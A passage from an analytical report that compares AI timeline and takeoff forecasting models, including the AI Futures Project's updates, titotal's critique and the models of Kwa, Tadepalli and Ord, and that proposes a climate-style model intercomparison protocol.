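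The August dates include the authors' personal adjustments. The earlier dates probably do too, since Lifland's starting date is more than a year later than the model's raw result of late 2030.

#### New time-horizon data in April

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians about a year and a half earlier, after METR revised its time horizon measurements and tested new systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

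Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That removes about 1.6 doublings. In a simple extrapolation, this moves his forecast earlier by about nine months at the old doubling time or six at the new one, which is between a third and a half of his total shift. The effect in the full model would be smaller if later doublings come faster than earlier ones.

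The update lists no such change for Lifland, yet his median moved about as far. His requirement in the original version was much higher, at about 125 years of work. That left more doublings to go, so the shorter doubling time shortened his timeline more. Personal adjustments may also have contributed, because the authors cited evidence from outside the model, such as Anthropic's coding product Claude Code reaching annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

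#### Uplift and revenue in August

The August update, which added uplift and revenue methods, moved Kokotajlo's median forward by about seven months and Lifland's by about five. Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had changed little and that the additional evidence made them somewhat more confident.

The evidence on uplift came largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey covered an AI system that was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to other researchers. With 3.5 months and his other values unchanged, the simplified uplift calculation would give a date about six months earlier.

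The surveys are hard to compare. The earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean, according to the AI Futures Project. Some of the apparent growth could come from differences in the respondents or the type of average.

The developers found that the leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, but they expected this to slow soon and estimated current growth at five- to sevenfold. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post objected that revenue can keep rising through wider adoption and generous financing without any gain in capability. If they are right, the effect on Kokotajlo's forecast is limited, because uplift has about half the weight in it, according to a commenter who quoted the model's website. Uplift alone gave a median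 of October 2027.

The August shifts reflect both the new inputs and the developers' changes to the equations. The old version assumed that today's progress was as fast as it would be if people did all the research. This assumption had become increasingly wrong and made the predicted dates too early. Correcting it should have moved the automated coder's predicted date later, so the new evidence may have moved the date earlier by more than the table shows. Running the old equations with the new inputs would separate the two effects.

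Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts stayed about two years apart, even though both forecasters saw the same evidence and used the same equations. The gap was much larger in the tails. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070.

#### METR's estimate in November

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate and got a median of February 2027, nearly two years earlier.

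Filtering changes many inputs at once, so the new date can't be attributed to any one of them. In the remaining runs, AI usually had better research taste than before filtering, about equal to the median human researcher's by September 2026, but the other parameters may have shifted too.

Simpler methods gave later dates. Extrapolating the growth in staff's own estimates of uplift put the superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research automated by AI put it in late 2027. Neither method includes further speed-up from automation. All the authors now thought this milestone was likely to arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

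Under the August model, the acceleration METR found was so unlikely that the developers looked for mistakes in the model. They considered wrong parameter values and features missing from the equations, but could not say with confidence which was the problem.

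## What happened when the equations changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced a timeline model it had published eight months earlier. The old model came with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Lifland chose parameters for both models, so comparing them shows how much new equations can change the same person's forecast.

Both models can forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does as much coding as a company would if it had 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its current best and working 30 times as fast. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model gives January 2027 and the new one December 2031.

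### Where the five years came from

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the delay to four changes:

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year | Input |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year | Input |
| A smaller boost to research from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years | Structure |
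| Compute for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year | Structure |

About two of the five years therefore come from the inputs and about three from the model structure. The developers also say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

The two-year item has two parts. The old model left out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled research effort, software's growth rate also doubled permanently. If instead the effort needed for steady growth rises with the square root of software efficiency, doubling the effort eventually makes software four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate returns to the old level. The developers had not noticed that their equations made the faster growth permanent.

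The other part concerns how quickly AI's contribution grows. In the old model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. The code interpolated between these values with geometric means, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the excess over 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. That would have given a speed-up of 1.87. The mistake accounts for about half of the difference between the two models' speed-ups, and the rest is because the intended method was also more optimistic than the new model.

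A comparison should list coding mistakes separately from inputs and structural choices. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), by the model's developers, estimates that fixing the model's coding mistake alone delays the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing all the problems that two outside critics found, along with a few smaller ones, moves the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowers the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The medians of the old and new models are about five years apart, so repairing the old model would have closed nearly half of the gap.

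The split in the table is also approximate, because the changes interact. Slower compute growth delays a forecast more when the model makes research depend on experiments, which the old model did not. Part of the year attributed to the compute and staff projections might therefore not have appeared under the old equations.

#### Comparing the right dates

Several newspapers overstated how much the forecasters had pushed back their timelines. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the articles compared different kinds of forecast. The older date, 2027, was the single most likely year for the scenario's main milestones, while the newer date came from one run of the new model with every parameter set to its median.

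A run with median parameters can also differ from the median of many runs. For the old model with Lifland's parameters, the single run gives January 2027, while the median of all runs is August 2027. One way such a gap can arise is that a few parameters far from their medians can delay a milestone by decades but bring it forward by only a year or two.

The developers' overall forecasts moved less than their model's did. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. Lifland had already expected the old model's dates to be too early, so his forecast included part of the correction before he found the errors.

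#### The effect on takeoff

The new equations also slowed the predicted takeoff. In the old model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste improves.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. At a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take 3.2 years, and infinitely many would take 3.3. At 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. But the new model also includes growing compute and some further coding gains, so its takeoffs are faster than this calculation suggests. Only 17% of its runs have a ratio as low as the old model's, yet 38% have a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median.

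The developers originally based the ratio on a guess about how long people would need, without AI's help, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The new model calculates it from research taste and the difficulty of finding ideas. The developers attribute most of the change to the rate at which AI's research taste improves, which they estimated from how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures.

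The change counts as structural because the old model had no parameter for this rate. The rate looks like an input, but the convention is that an input must mean the same thing in both models. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameters.

### Whether the equations forced an early date

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 model. One of its main targets was the curve for METR's time horizon. In nearly half of the model's runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then

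time for n doublings = T · (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

As n increases, this approaches T/(1−d). With the model's central values of T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. AI's help with research shortens this time.

Titotal objected that the time horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether AI can currently do tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The time horizon required for a superhuman coder hardly matters either, because the curve passes every finite length before that date. When one reader entered 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the other runs used curves that do not become infinite.

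Past data could not show which curve was right. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the developers agree that many curves fit the data, and they rely mainly on two conceptual arguments instead.

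METR measures tasks by how long they take people. One argument is that an AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length would therefore have no finite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

The other argument is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new specialist knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires getting better at planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes. Progress in these general skills should help with many long tasks.

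Both arguments support a curve that steepens at some point, but neither shows that it has already started to steepen or that each doubling should be easier by a constant percentage. Lifland tested the constant percentage by estimating the relative difficulty of different doublings, then calculating the d his estimates implied. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks gave a d of about 0.93, while comparing a few weeks with a few years gave about 0.7. By his estimates, a constant 0.9 is too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. He kept the constant because he found no better function that was equally simple.

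#### Changing the starting point

The developers answer the nanosecond example by saying that nobody should change the starting time horizon without also changing the doubling time. If long time horizons are easier to double than short ones, an AI with a much shorter time horizon should also have a much longer doubling time.

For example, suppose a time horizon of 15 minutes takes five months to double and d is 0.9. The limit is then 50 months away. Getting from one millisecond to 15 minutes takes almost 20 doublings, so at one millisecond the first doubling would take about 40 months instead of five. The limit would then be more than 33 years away, which is much more sensible.

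This answers the objection about the starting point. It doesn't reduce the forecast's dependence on d, because with today's time horizon and doubling time held fixed, that one number determines the limit:

| Value of d, with a first doubling of 4.5 months | Time until the time horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 months |
| 0.92 | 56 months |
| 0.95 | 90 months |
| 1 | Never |

The curve was only part of the reason for the old model's early date. Setting d to 1, so that the time horizon grows exponentially apart from AI's help with research, delays the median-parameter run's date by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028.

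The same choice matters more in the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo reported in December 2025 that switching to an exponential curve would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034, with his other parameters unchanged. But when he also entered the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential curve gave 2030, so changing one input removed most of the delay caused by the structural change.

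Titotal also ran the old model backwards in time. Because of the faulty averaging, it gave AI speed-ups below 1, which would mean that AI had slowed researchers down in earlier years. With the mistake fixed, the speed-up approaches 1 in the past, as it should, and the steepening curve also fits earlier time horizons better. The developers admit that the better fit was partly luck, because they had not checked it before publication.

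### What Kwa's simplification changed

Kwa instead removed equations, including those for time horizon and research taste. His much smaller model for METR still gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, and he concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two models use different milestones and Kwa based his compute path after 2030 on the AI Futures Model's. Some of his changes also offset each other. Ruling out full automation and substitution between tasks delays the date, while his formula for combining labour and compute brings it forward.

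The main advantage of Kwa's version is that it has no counterpart to d, the parameter that can move the AI Futures Model's predicted date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa argued that uplift estimates would narrow the range because they measure AI's effect on research more directly.

One of the AI Futures Model's developers doubted this, and also found Kwa's model implausibly confident that 99% automation would happen before 2040. Kwa agreed that his own view was less certain than his model, but he offered a calculation to show that the evidence already counted against the longest timelines:

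1. If the uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, AI was doing 37.5% of the work in his simplified equations.
2. If AI had done at most 20% a year earlier, the odds of AI being able to do a given task had risen about 2.4-fold in a year.
3. Extending the curve at this slope gives 95% automation when the time horizon reaches about 14 years.
4. Lifland's requirement for the automated coder was 125 years. The lower figure should give a date before about 2045, even if the time horizon grows no faster than exponentially.

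The 1.6 figure came from the AI Futures Model's website, and the developer said it should have been 1.8. The higher figure makes the curve steeper and the date earlier under Kwa's method. But the developer's main objection was that nobody knew enough about current uplift or about whether automation follows this kind of curve. After talking, the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be a better basis than time horizons by the end of 2026, though they may have differed on how likely that was.

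Kwa and the developer came closer to agreeing about the formula for labour and compute. The developer accepted Kwa's Cobb-Douglas function as a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, but it would work less well in the AI Futures Model, where AI can take over all coding and the ratio of labour to compute can change much more.

#### Adding bottlenecks

A commenter tested a different structural change by generalising Kwa's equations to include bottlenecks. This moved the date by only about two years, although economists usually consider bottlenecks crucial and the commenter had expected a large effect. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute made much more difference.

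The small effect may be due to how Kwa's inputs grow. In runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, compute per human or AI coder stays about the same as today. A formula that penalises a shortage of either input has little effect if both grow together. In runs that reach 99% by 2030, each coder has much less compute, so bottlenecks could matter more.

The result also covers only the automation of AI research. Kwa thought he differed from Jones and Tonetti mainly on whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If it is, weak links could hold back economic growth for decades without delaying his milestone by much.

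### One condition for acceleration or two

Researchers use models of a software-driven takeoff to study whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in compute or human staff. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden model this as depending mainly on whether the returns to research are above 1. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

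They adjust their estimates upwards because better software can also make AI more capable with the same compute. They express every gain as a larger number of AI workers. The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit for research taste, since having better judgement about experiments is different from having more researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related objection to models that treat all research labour as one quantity. In such models, enough first-year students can do the work of an outstanding researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. He gives each its own return:

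efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Lasting acceleration requires both returns to be above 1.

Neither efficiency nor capability is enough on its own. If AI becomes a thousand times more efficient but people still have to do half of the tasks, those tasks soon limit the research. A company with 100 researchers and enough compute to supply the work of 300 more has a total research labour of 400 however many tasks AI can do, because automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

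#### Measuring capability

Nobody can observe the automated share directly, so Tadepalli estimated its growth from METR's time horizon. He assumed an AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. He used 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. In his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

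Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Software alone would therefore shrink the human-only share by about 69% a year. This gives a capability return of 3.45, compared with an efficiency return of 1.07. Even with no substitution between tasks, the capability return would be about 1.35.

The efficiency return is much closer to the threshold, and lowering it by 6% would prevent lasting acceleration in the central case. The data are too weak to detect a difference that small. For instance, the efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figure mostly covers the period since late 2022.

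#### Changing only the condition

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs and reported how often each return was above 1. The results show the effect of changing the condition while keeping the inputs exactly the same:

| Condition for lasting acceleration | Share of draws that meet it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency return above 1 | 56% |
| Capability return above 1 | 85% |
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |

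Replacing a single condition on efficiency with the two-part condition lowers the share of draws that accelerate by seven percentage points. The inputs matter much more. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

However, the seven-point difference comes from only one structural change. Adding compute for experiments, treating research taste separately or allowing full automation could change the result by much more.

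#### Why Kwa and Tadepalli disagree

Kwa's model never produces lasting acceleration from software alone within his parameter ranges, while Tadepalli's does in about half of the draws. Kwa assumes that AI labour is never scarce on automated tasks, so his model has only a capability condition. Tadepalli's also has an efficiency condition, but this doesn't explain the difference, because an extra condition could only make acceleration rarer.

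At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, the capability return is about 0.11. Tadepalli's 3.45 is about 30 times as high, and the gap comes from three quantities that multiply together:

| Quantity | Kwa, midpoints | Tadepalli, central values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research labour | 0.33 | 1.07 | 3.3 |
| Fall in the human-only share for each 1% gain in software efficiency | 0.35% | 1.26% | 3.6 |
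| Gain from substitution between tasks, 1/(1−σ) | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The return to labour is lower in Kwa's model because he attributes most research output to compute, while Tadepalli measures research effort by staff alone. This difference comes mostly from the equations. The difference in how the human-only share falls is closer to a difference in inputs, since Kwa's range is an educated guess and Tadepalli's value comes from time horizons. But Kwa includes new abilities in "software efficiency" and Tadepalli does not, which exaggerates this part of the gap.

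Using Tadepalli's elasticity in Kwa's model would raise the return from about 0.11 to 0.29, still far below 1. To produce acceleration, the model would also need a higher return to labour or faster automation.

### Adding time to the feedback loop

In the standard equation for AI-driven research, any growth that stays faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson and Houlden's condition comes from this kind of equation. In Tadepalli's model, too, lasting acceleration always leads to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the equation's form.

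The standard form makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of the current level, A. If the speed is A² and A starts at 1, then A becomes infinite after one unit of time. Ord points out that with some other forms, such as a speed of A·log A, the growth rate keeps rising but A never becomes infinite. These equations occupy a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

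They become more relevant once the model includes the time AI needs to produce an improved successor, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose AI's level, A, increases by A² in each step, and each step takes one unit of time. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. A grows extremely fast but remains finite after any number of steps. It can become infinite by a finite date only if the steps get shorter quickly enough.

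In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computing speed and then work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, until computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computing speed is instead 32 times its starting value after four years and 512 times after five. Growth accelerates at first and then becomes exponential, with computing speed doubling every three months.

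Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time, because training an AI and manufacturing chips both take time. He expects growth to speed up as AI takes over research, then continue at a high but steady rate, and eventually level off near some limit. The early part of this path could look the same as growth towards infinity. If AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, growth would be faster than exponential, but that could happen on either path.

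When Lifland and colleagues added training time to the AI Futures Model, takeoff became somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters. The change has little effect on the date of an automated coder, because progress before that point is slow relative to the length of a training run.

Halstead suspected that the model still left out other steps that researchers must complete one after another. In his overall forecast, he therefore gave a 25% chance that such delays would make the takeoff from automated coder to expert-level AI take at least six months.

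## How to organise a standing comparison of AI models

Researchers have mostly rerun one AI forecasting model at a time. Each researcher chose which inputs to change and which results to report, so their findings are hard to combine. No published exercise appears to have run timeline, takeoff and growth models on the same set of inputs.

Other fields routinely hold *model intercomparisons*, in which several teams run the same experiments on their own models and report the same outputs. Sarma and colleagues note that large communities of experts have developed climate models over decades, while small teams build the influential AI forecasting models without systematic outside review.

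### What climate modellers do

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has compared the world's main climate models since the mid-1990s. Before such projects, modelling groups usually analysed their results alone or with close collaborators, as Durack, Taylor and colleagues recount in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (2025). A forerunner in the late 1980s showed the value of working together. Modellers applied the same change in sea surface temperature to 19 versions of atmospheric models and found that the models gave different warming mainly because their clouds responded differently. Their question was narrow, so they needed only a few output variables.

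CMIP relies on common experiments, a common output format and an open archive. In the sixth round, every group had to run a small core set of experiments, such as one in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year and one in which it quadruples at once. Modellers usually run these while developing a model, so joining took little extra work. Everything else was optional, and the organisers approved an additional set of experiments only if at least eight groups committed to it.

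The common format gives each output variable a fixed name and unit, so one analysis program can read every model's results. Anyone can download the data, which helps catch mistakes. In the third round, users reported errors caused by a serious bug in one centre's model, and the organisers withdrew all of that centre's simulations.

The organisers set up a central store of shared input files only for the sixth round. In the fifth, groups simulated the past with different records of volcanic eruptions, solar variability and land use, so some of the apparent differences between models could have come from the data.

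CMIP also shows how such a project can grow too large. It went from one experiment in its first round to 322 in its sixth, when the organisers requested 2,062 output variables. No group supplied 185 of these, and only one or two groups supplied another 377. *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025) reports that modelling centres told the organisers they could not keep working this way. The seventh round therefore has a smaller set of priority experiments.

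A young field can use the same approach on a much smaller scale. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight machine-learning climate models from six groups, less than two years after the exercise was proposed. All the groups trained their models on the same weather records and published their results in CMIP's format. The models simulated the past climate about as well as a conventional model, though some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions diverged in tests outside the range of the training data, such as simulations with oceans 2 °C or 4 °C warmer. AI forecasting models could likewise agree about the recent past but diverge about a period when AI does most research.

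### Energy and agriculture

Economic models resemble the AI models more closely than climate models do. The Electric Power Research Institute created the Energy Modeling Forum, which has brought modellers and users of their results together at Stanford University since 1976. Its working groups include energy analysts and people from government and private companies, according to the preface to the forum's *Energy Efficiency and Climate Change Mitigation* (2011).

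The forum's first study compared six models of how energy affects the rest of the economy. An expert or technical team represented each model, and the group agreed on common assumptions and scenarios. According to the summary of the Energy Modeling Forum's *EMF 1 Energy and Economy* (1977), the group focused on how much the same change in the energy sector affected each model's results, rather than on absolute forecasts of output or energy use. This approach is useful when models start from different baselines.

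The Energy Modeling Forum's final report on that study, *Energy and the economy*, found that energy's effect on the economy depended mainly on energy's share of economic value, how easily labour and capital could replace energy, and how the energy supply affected investment. The AI growth models differ on close equivalents of all three: the share of tasks that AI can do, the elasticity of substitution, and how quickly AI labour accumulates.

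Agricultural economists organised a similar comparison because studies of future food markets had reached contradictory conclusions. *Why Do Global Long-term Scenarios for Agriculture Differ?* (von Lampe, Willenbockel and colleagues, 2014) describes how they ran ten global economic models with the same main drivers. They compared a reference scenario with others that varied the economy, the climate and the use of crops for fuel.

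The details still differed significantly, both in the reference scenario and in the responses to each change. One cause was differences in basic parameters, some of which were hidden in the equations for market behaviour. Models that share their main inputs can therefore still differ in other inputs. In AI models, two developers could agree on compute growth and software progress but use very different values for how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

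### Six climate-economy models on shared ranges

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) is the closest precedent for separating inputs from model structure. It uses six models that combine the economy and the climate. The simplest, DICE, treats the world as one region and has 25 equations. One of the most complex models connects an economic model of 16 regions to a full simulation of the climate.

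The researchers varied three inputs: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide). Each input had to matter, fit naturally into all six models, and have a range they could describe with probabilities. They also wanted an input for clean technology but could not find one that worked in every model.

The study had four steps:

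1. Each team ran its model with five values of each input: its own baseline, two lower values and two higher ones. Covering every combination took 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs.
2. For each model, Gillingham and colleagues fitted a simple equation that reproduced the results without running the model again. For warming by 2100, these equations explained more than 99.5% of the variance.
3. They chose one probability distribution for each input. The population distribution came from demographers' projections and the one for climate sensitivity from a published study. For growth in output per person, they surveyed experts and received 13 complete answers.
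4. They drew a million values from each distribution and entered them into the equations for all six models.

The table shows how much of the total uncertainty came from differences between the models. The total uncertainty also includes the effect of the three inputs.

| Result for 2100, unless stated | Standard deviation between models as a share of the total | The same result as a share of the variance |
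|---|---|---|
| World output | 14% | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration | 24% | 6% |
| Warming | 26% | 7% |
| Population | 28% | 8% |
| Emissions | 38% | 14% |
| Damage from climate change | 45% | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 80% | 64% |

The figures in the middle column are ratios of standard deviations, as the published table's footnote says, although the table's title calls them shares of variance. The text supports the footnote, because it gives a standard deviation for warming of 0.26 °C between models and 0.95 °C in total. The last column squares the ratios to get shares of variance, so it is the column to compare with the Sobol indices used earlier for AI models.

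Inputs therefore mattered much more than the choice of model for most results. The exception was the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Of the three models that calculate it, two gave medians of $15 and $18 a ton, while the third, which has a different equation for climate damage, gave $2.

Of the three inputs, growth in output per person contributed by far the most uncertainty to most results, although researchers had studied it least. An AI comparison could be similarly useful by showing which measurement would most reduce uncertainty across several models.

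#### Limits of the study

The split doesn't fully separate models from inputs, because each team varied the inputs around its own baseline. Differences between baselines therefore counted as differences between models. The clearest example is population, which is an input in most of the models, so their equations can't explain much of the 28% in the table.

The low figure for world output is partly a result of the study's design, which made the models' output more alike. The models represent technology too differently to share a technology parameter, so Gillingham and colleagues had each team adjust its own until output per person grew by the required amount.

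Climate sensitivity caused the opposite problem. Changing it usually means changing other parameters that determine how quickly the climate warms, and the teams did this differently. Raising climate sensitivity by 1 °C added two and a half times as much warming by 2100 in some models as in others. Some of that difference may come from the teams' adjustments rather than the models' original equations.

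Most AI models don't need the fitted equations from the second step, because they are small enough to run thousands of times directly. The equations could also mislead. They worked well for climate because the results changed smoothly with the inputs, but in some takeoff models a small change in the returns to research determines whether progress accelerates or slows down. Even in the climate study, the fitted equation for DICE overestimated warming at very high economic growth, because it did not account for fossil fuels running out.

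### A frozen input file

A comparison of AI models could begin with an input file that nobody changes until the round ends. Each entry would give a central value, a range, a unit, a start date, a source and an exact definition. The entry for compute growth might give a central value of 3x per year and a range of 2.6x to 4.5x, and specify whether these apply to the largest training run or to all of a company's compute.

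All models should start from the same month. October 2025 would be a good choice because it is just before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Developers could then fit their models to earlier data and test them on the following year.

The file should also state which inputs tend to move together. For example, AI companies' spending on chips and their hiring both depend on how much money investors provide. Gillingham and colleagues tested the effect of such links by correlating population growth with economic growth. A perfect positive correlation raised the standard deviation of warming by 9%, and a 25% correlation raised it by about 2%. Correlations may matter more in AI models with feedback, so each team should run its model with and without correlated inputs.

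When a model has no parameter that matches an entry in the file, teams can follow the climate study and match an observable result instead. For example, if the file gives software progress as 3x per year, a user of Kwa's model can enter that rate directly, while a user of Davidson's model has to adjust other parameters until the model produces it.

The file must also specify which of those parameters to adjust. Otherwise, two teams could follow the same instruction and get very different takeoffs. In the 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, for example, more than one choice would have matched the observed software progress.

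### The four runs

The core of the protocol would be four runs of each model:

| Run | Inputs | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| One | The developers' own | The disagreement as it stands |
| Two | Shared values and ranges | The disagreement that remains once the main inputs match |
| Three | Shared central values, with one input at a time moved to each end of its range | How strongly each model responds to the same change |
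| Four | Shared values, with feedback loops switched off | How much each forecast depends on AI speeding up its own progress |

Developers should submit run one before they see the results of the other runs, so that nobody can quietly move a forecast closer to the rest. The organisers should decide in advance which quantities count as inputs. To work out how much of the gap between two models' forecasts comes from their inputs and how much from the models themselves, they would need two more runs, one of each model on the other's inputs.

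#### When shared inputs don't fit together

The main objection to run two is that developers choose inputs as a set. GATE's developers, for instance, chose its starting level of automation to fit actual spending on compute. If an organiser changes only compute growth, the model may no longer match present conditions, and its forecast would be a poor test of its equations.

Run two should therefore have two versions. In the first, the team changes only the shared values. In the second, the developers may also adjust a short list of other parameters until the model again matches the facts at the start date, and they would publish every adjustment. If the two versions give similar forecasts, the objection doesn't matter much for that model. If the forecasts are far apart, readers should rely more on the second version and attribute part of the apparent structural difference to mismatched inputs.

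Developers may also believe that a shared value is wrong for their model. They could say so next to the results, but the first run already shows the model's output with their preferred values.

#### One input at a time

Run three follows the Energy Modeling Forum in comparing how models respond to a change. Climate modellers do something similar when they simulate the twentieth century with only one influence changing, such as greenhouse gases.

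This run can't detect interactions between inputs, so the organisers should also vary the most influential inputs together in a small grid. With five values for each of three inputs, the grid would need 125 runs, as in the climate study. That is a trivial amount of computing for most AI models.

#### Switching off the feedback

In run four, each team would hold AI's contribution at its level on the start date. Setting it to zero would be a mistake if AI was already helping, because the measured rate of software progress includes that help.

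How the team would switch off feedback in run four depends on the model. In Kwa's model, the automated share would still rise as an output, but the equation for software progress would use the share's starting value. In Davidson's, the team would freeze AI's effects on software research, hardware research and economic growth, first together and then one by one. GATE's planner would have to follow a fixed investment path, and AI research would stay at its starting pace. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the team would stop additional output from funding additional research. Cotra's model and the Direct Approach have no feedback, so their run four would repeat run two.

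A rough calculation with Kwa's equations shows why this run is worthwhile. Suppose AI does 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026 and the other parameters are near the middle of Kwa's ranges (α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7, β = 0.65 and 1/v = 2.85). By January 2029, AI does about 88% of the tasks with the feedback and about 87% without it. The feedback brings a given level of automation forward by less than two months, because rapid growth in compute and staff produces nearly all of the acceleration.

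In Davidson's best-guess scenario, by contrast, feedback shortens takeoff from about 12 years to 5. The two results use different inputs and cover different stages of AI progress, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the models disagree. Running both models on the same inputs over the same stages would show the size of the disagreement.

### Reporting the results

Each team would report the five yearly quantities described earlier, from effective compute to growth in world output, and leave a blank where its model has no value. CMIP's hundreds of unused variables are a good reason to keep the list short. A plain table with fixed column names and one row for each simulation and year would be enough.

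The organisers should not publish an average of the models as the main result. An average depends on which models happen to be included, even though it looks more reliable than any single forecast. It can also describe a future that no model predicts. If half the models forecast an economic explosion in the 2030s and the other half forecast 3% growth throughout, their average is a moderate boom.

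The spread between models' average forecasts understates uncertainty because it leaves out uncertainty about the inputs. In the climate study, the standard deviation between the models' average forecasts of warming was just over a quarter of the total. A chart with one line for each AI model would have the same problem, so it should show a range for each model, based on the same input ranges.

#### Models with common ancestors

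Agreement between the models would be weak evidence that they are right, because many of them are related. Davidson's model, GATE and the Direct Approach all build on Cotra's, and Epoch AI programmed all three. Kwa took part of his compute path from the AI Futures Model. A mistaken assumption about how effective compute relates to automation could affect all of these forecasts.

Past comparisons can also make models more alike. Gillingham and colleagues found that the six climate-economy models gave very similar results at their own baselines, with 3.75 to 4.25 °C of warming by 2100. They thought this was probably because modellers had revised their baselines after earlier comparisons. The models diverged much more when population, productivity and climate sensitivity were all high.

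The organisers could publish a chart showing which equations, data and code each model took from others, then repeat the analysis leaving out one group of related models at a time. GATE's agreement with Jones and Tonetti's model would be more informative than its agreement with Davidson's, because Jones and Tonetti estimated automation from decades of data on US industries, not from the compute needed to train AI.

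This problem is also a reason to build new models. Sarma and colleagues recommend developing competing models with different structural assumptions, to find out whether forecasters agree because they are right or because they share blind spots.

### Archived code

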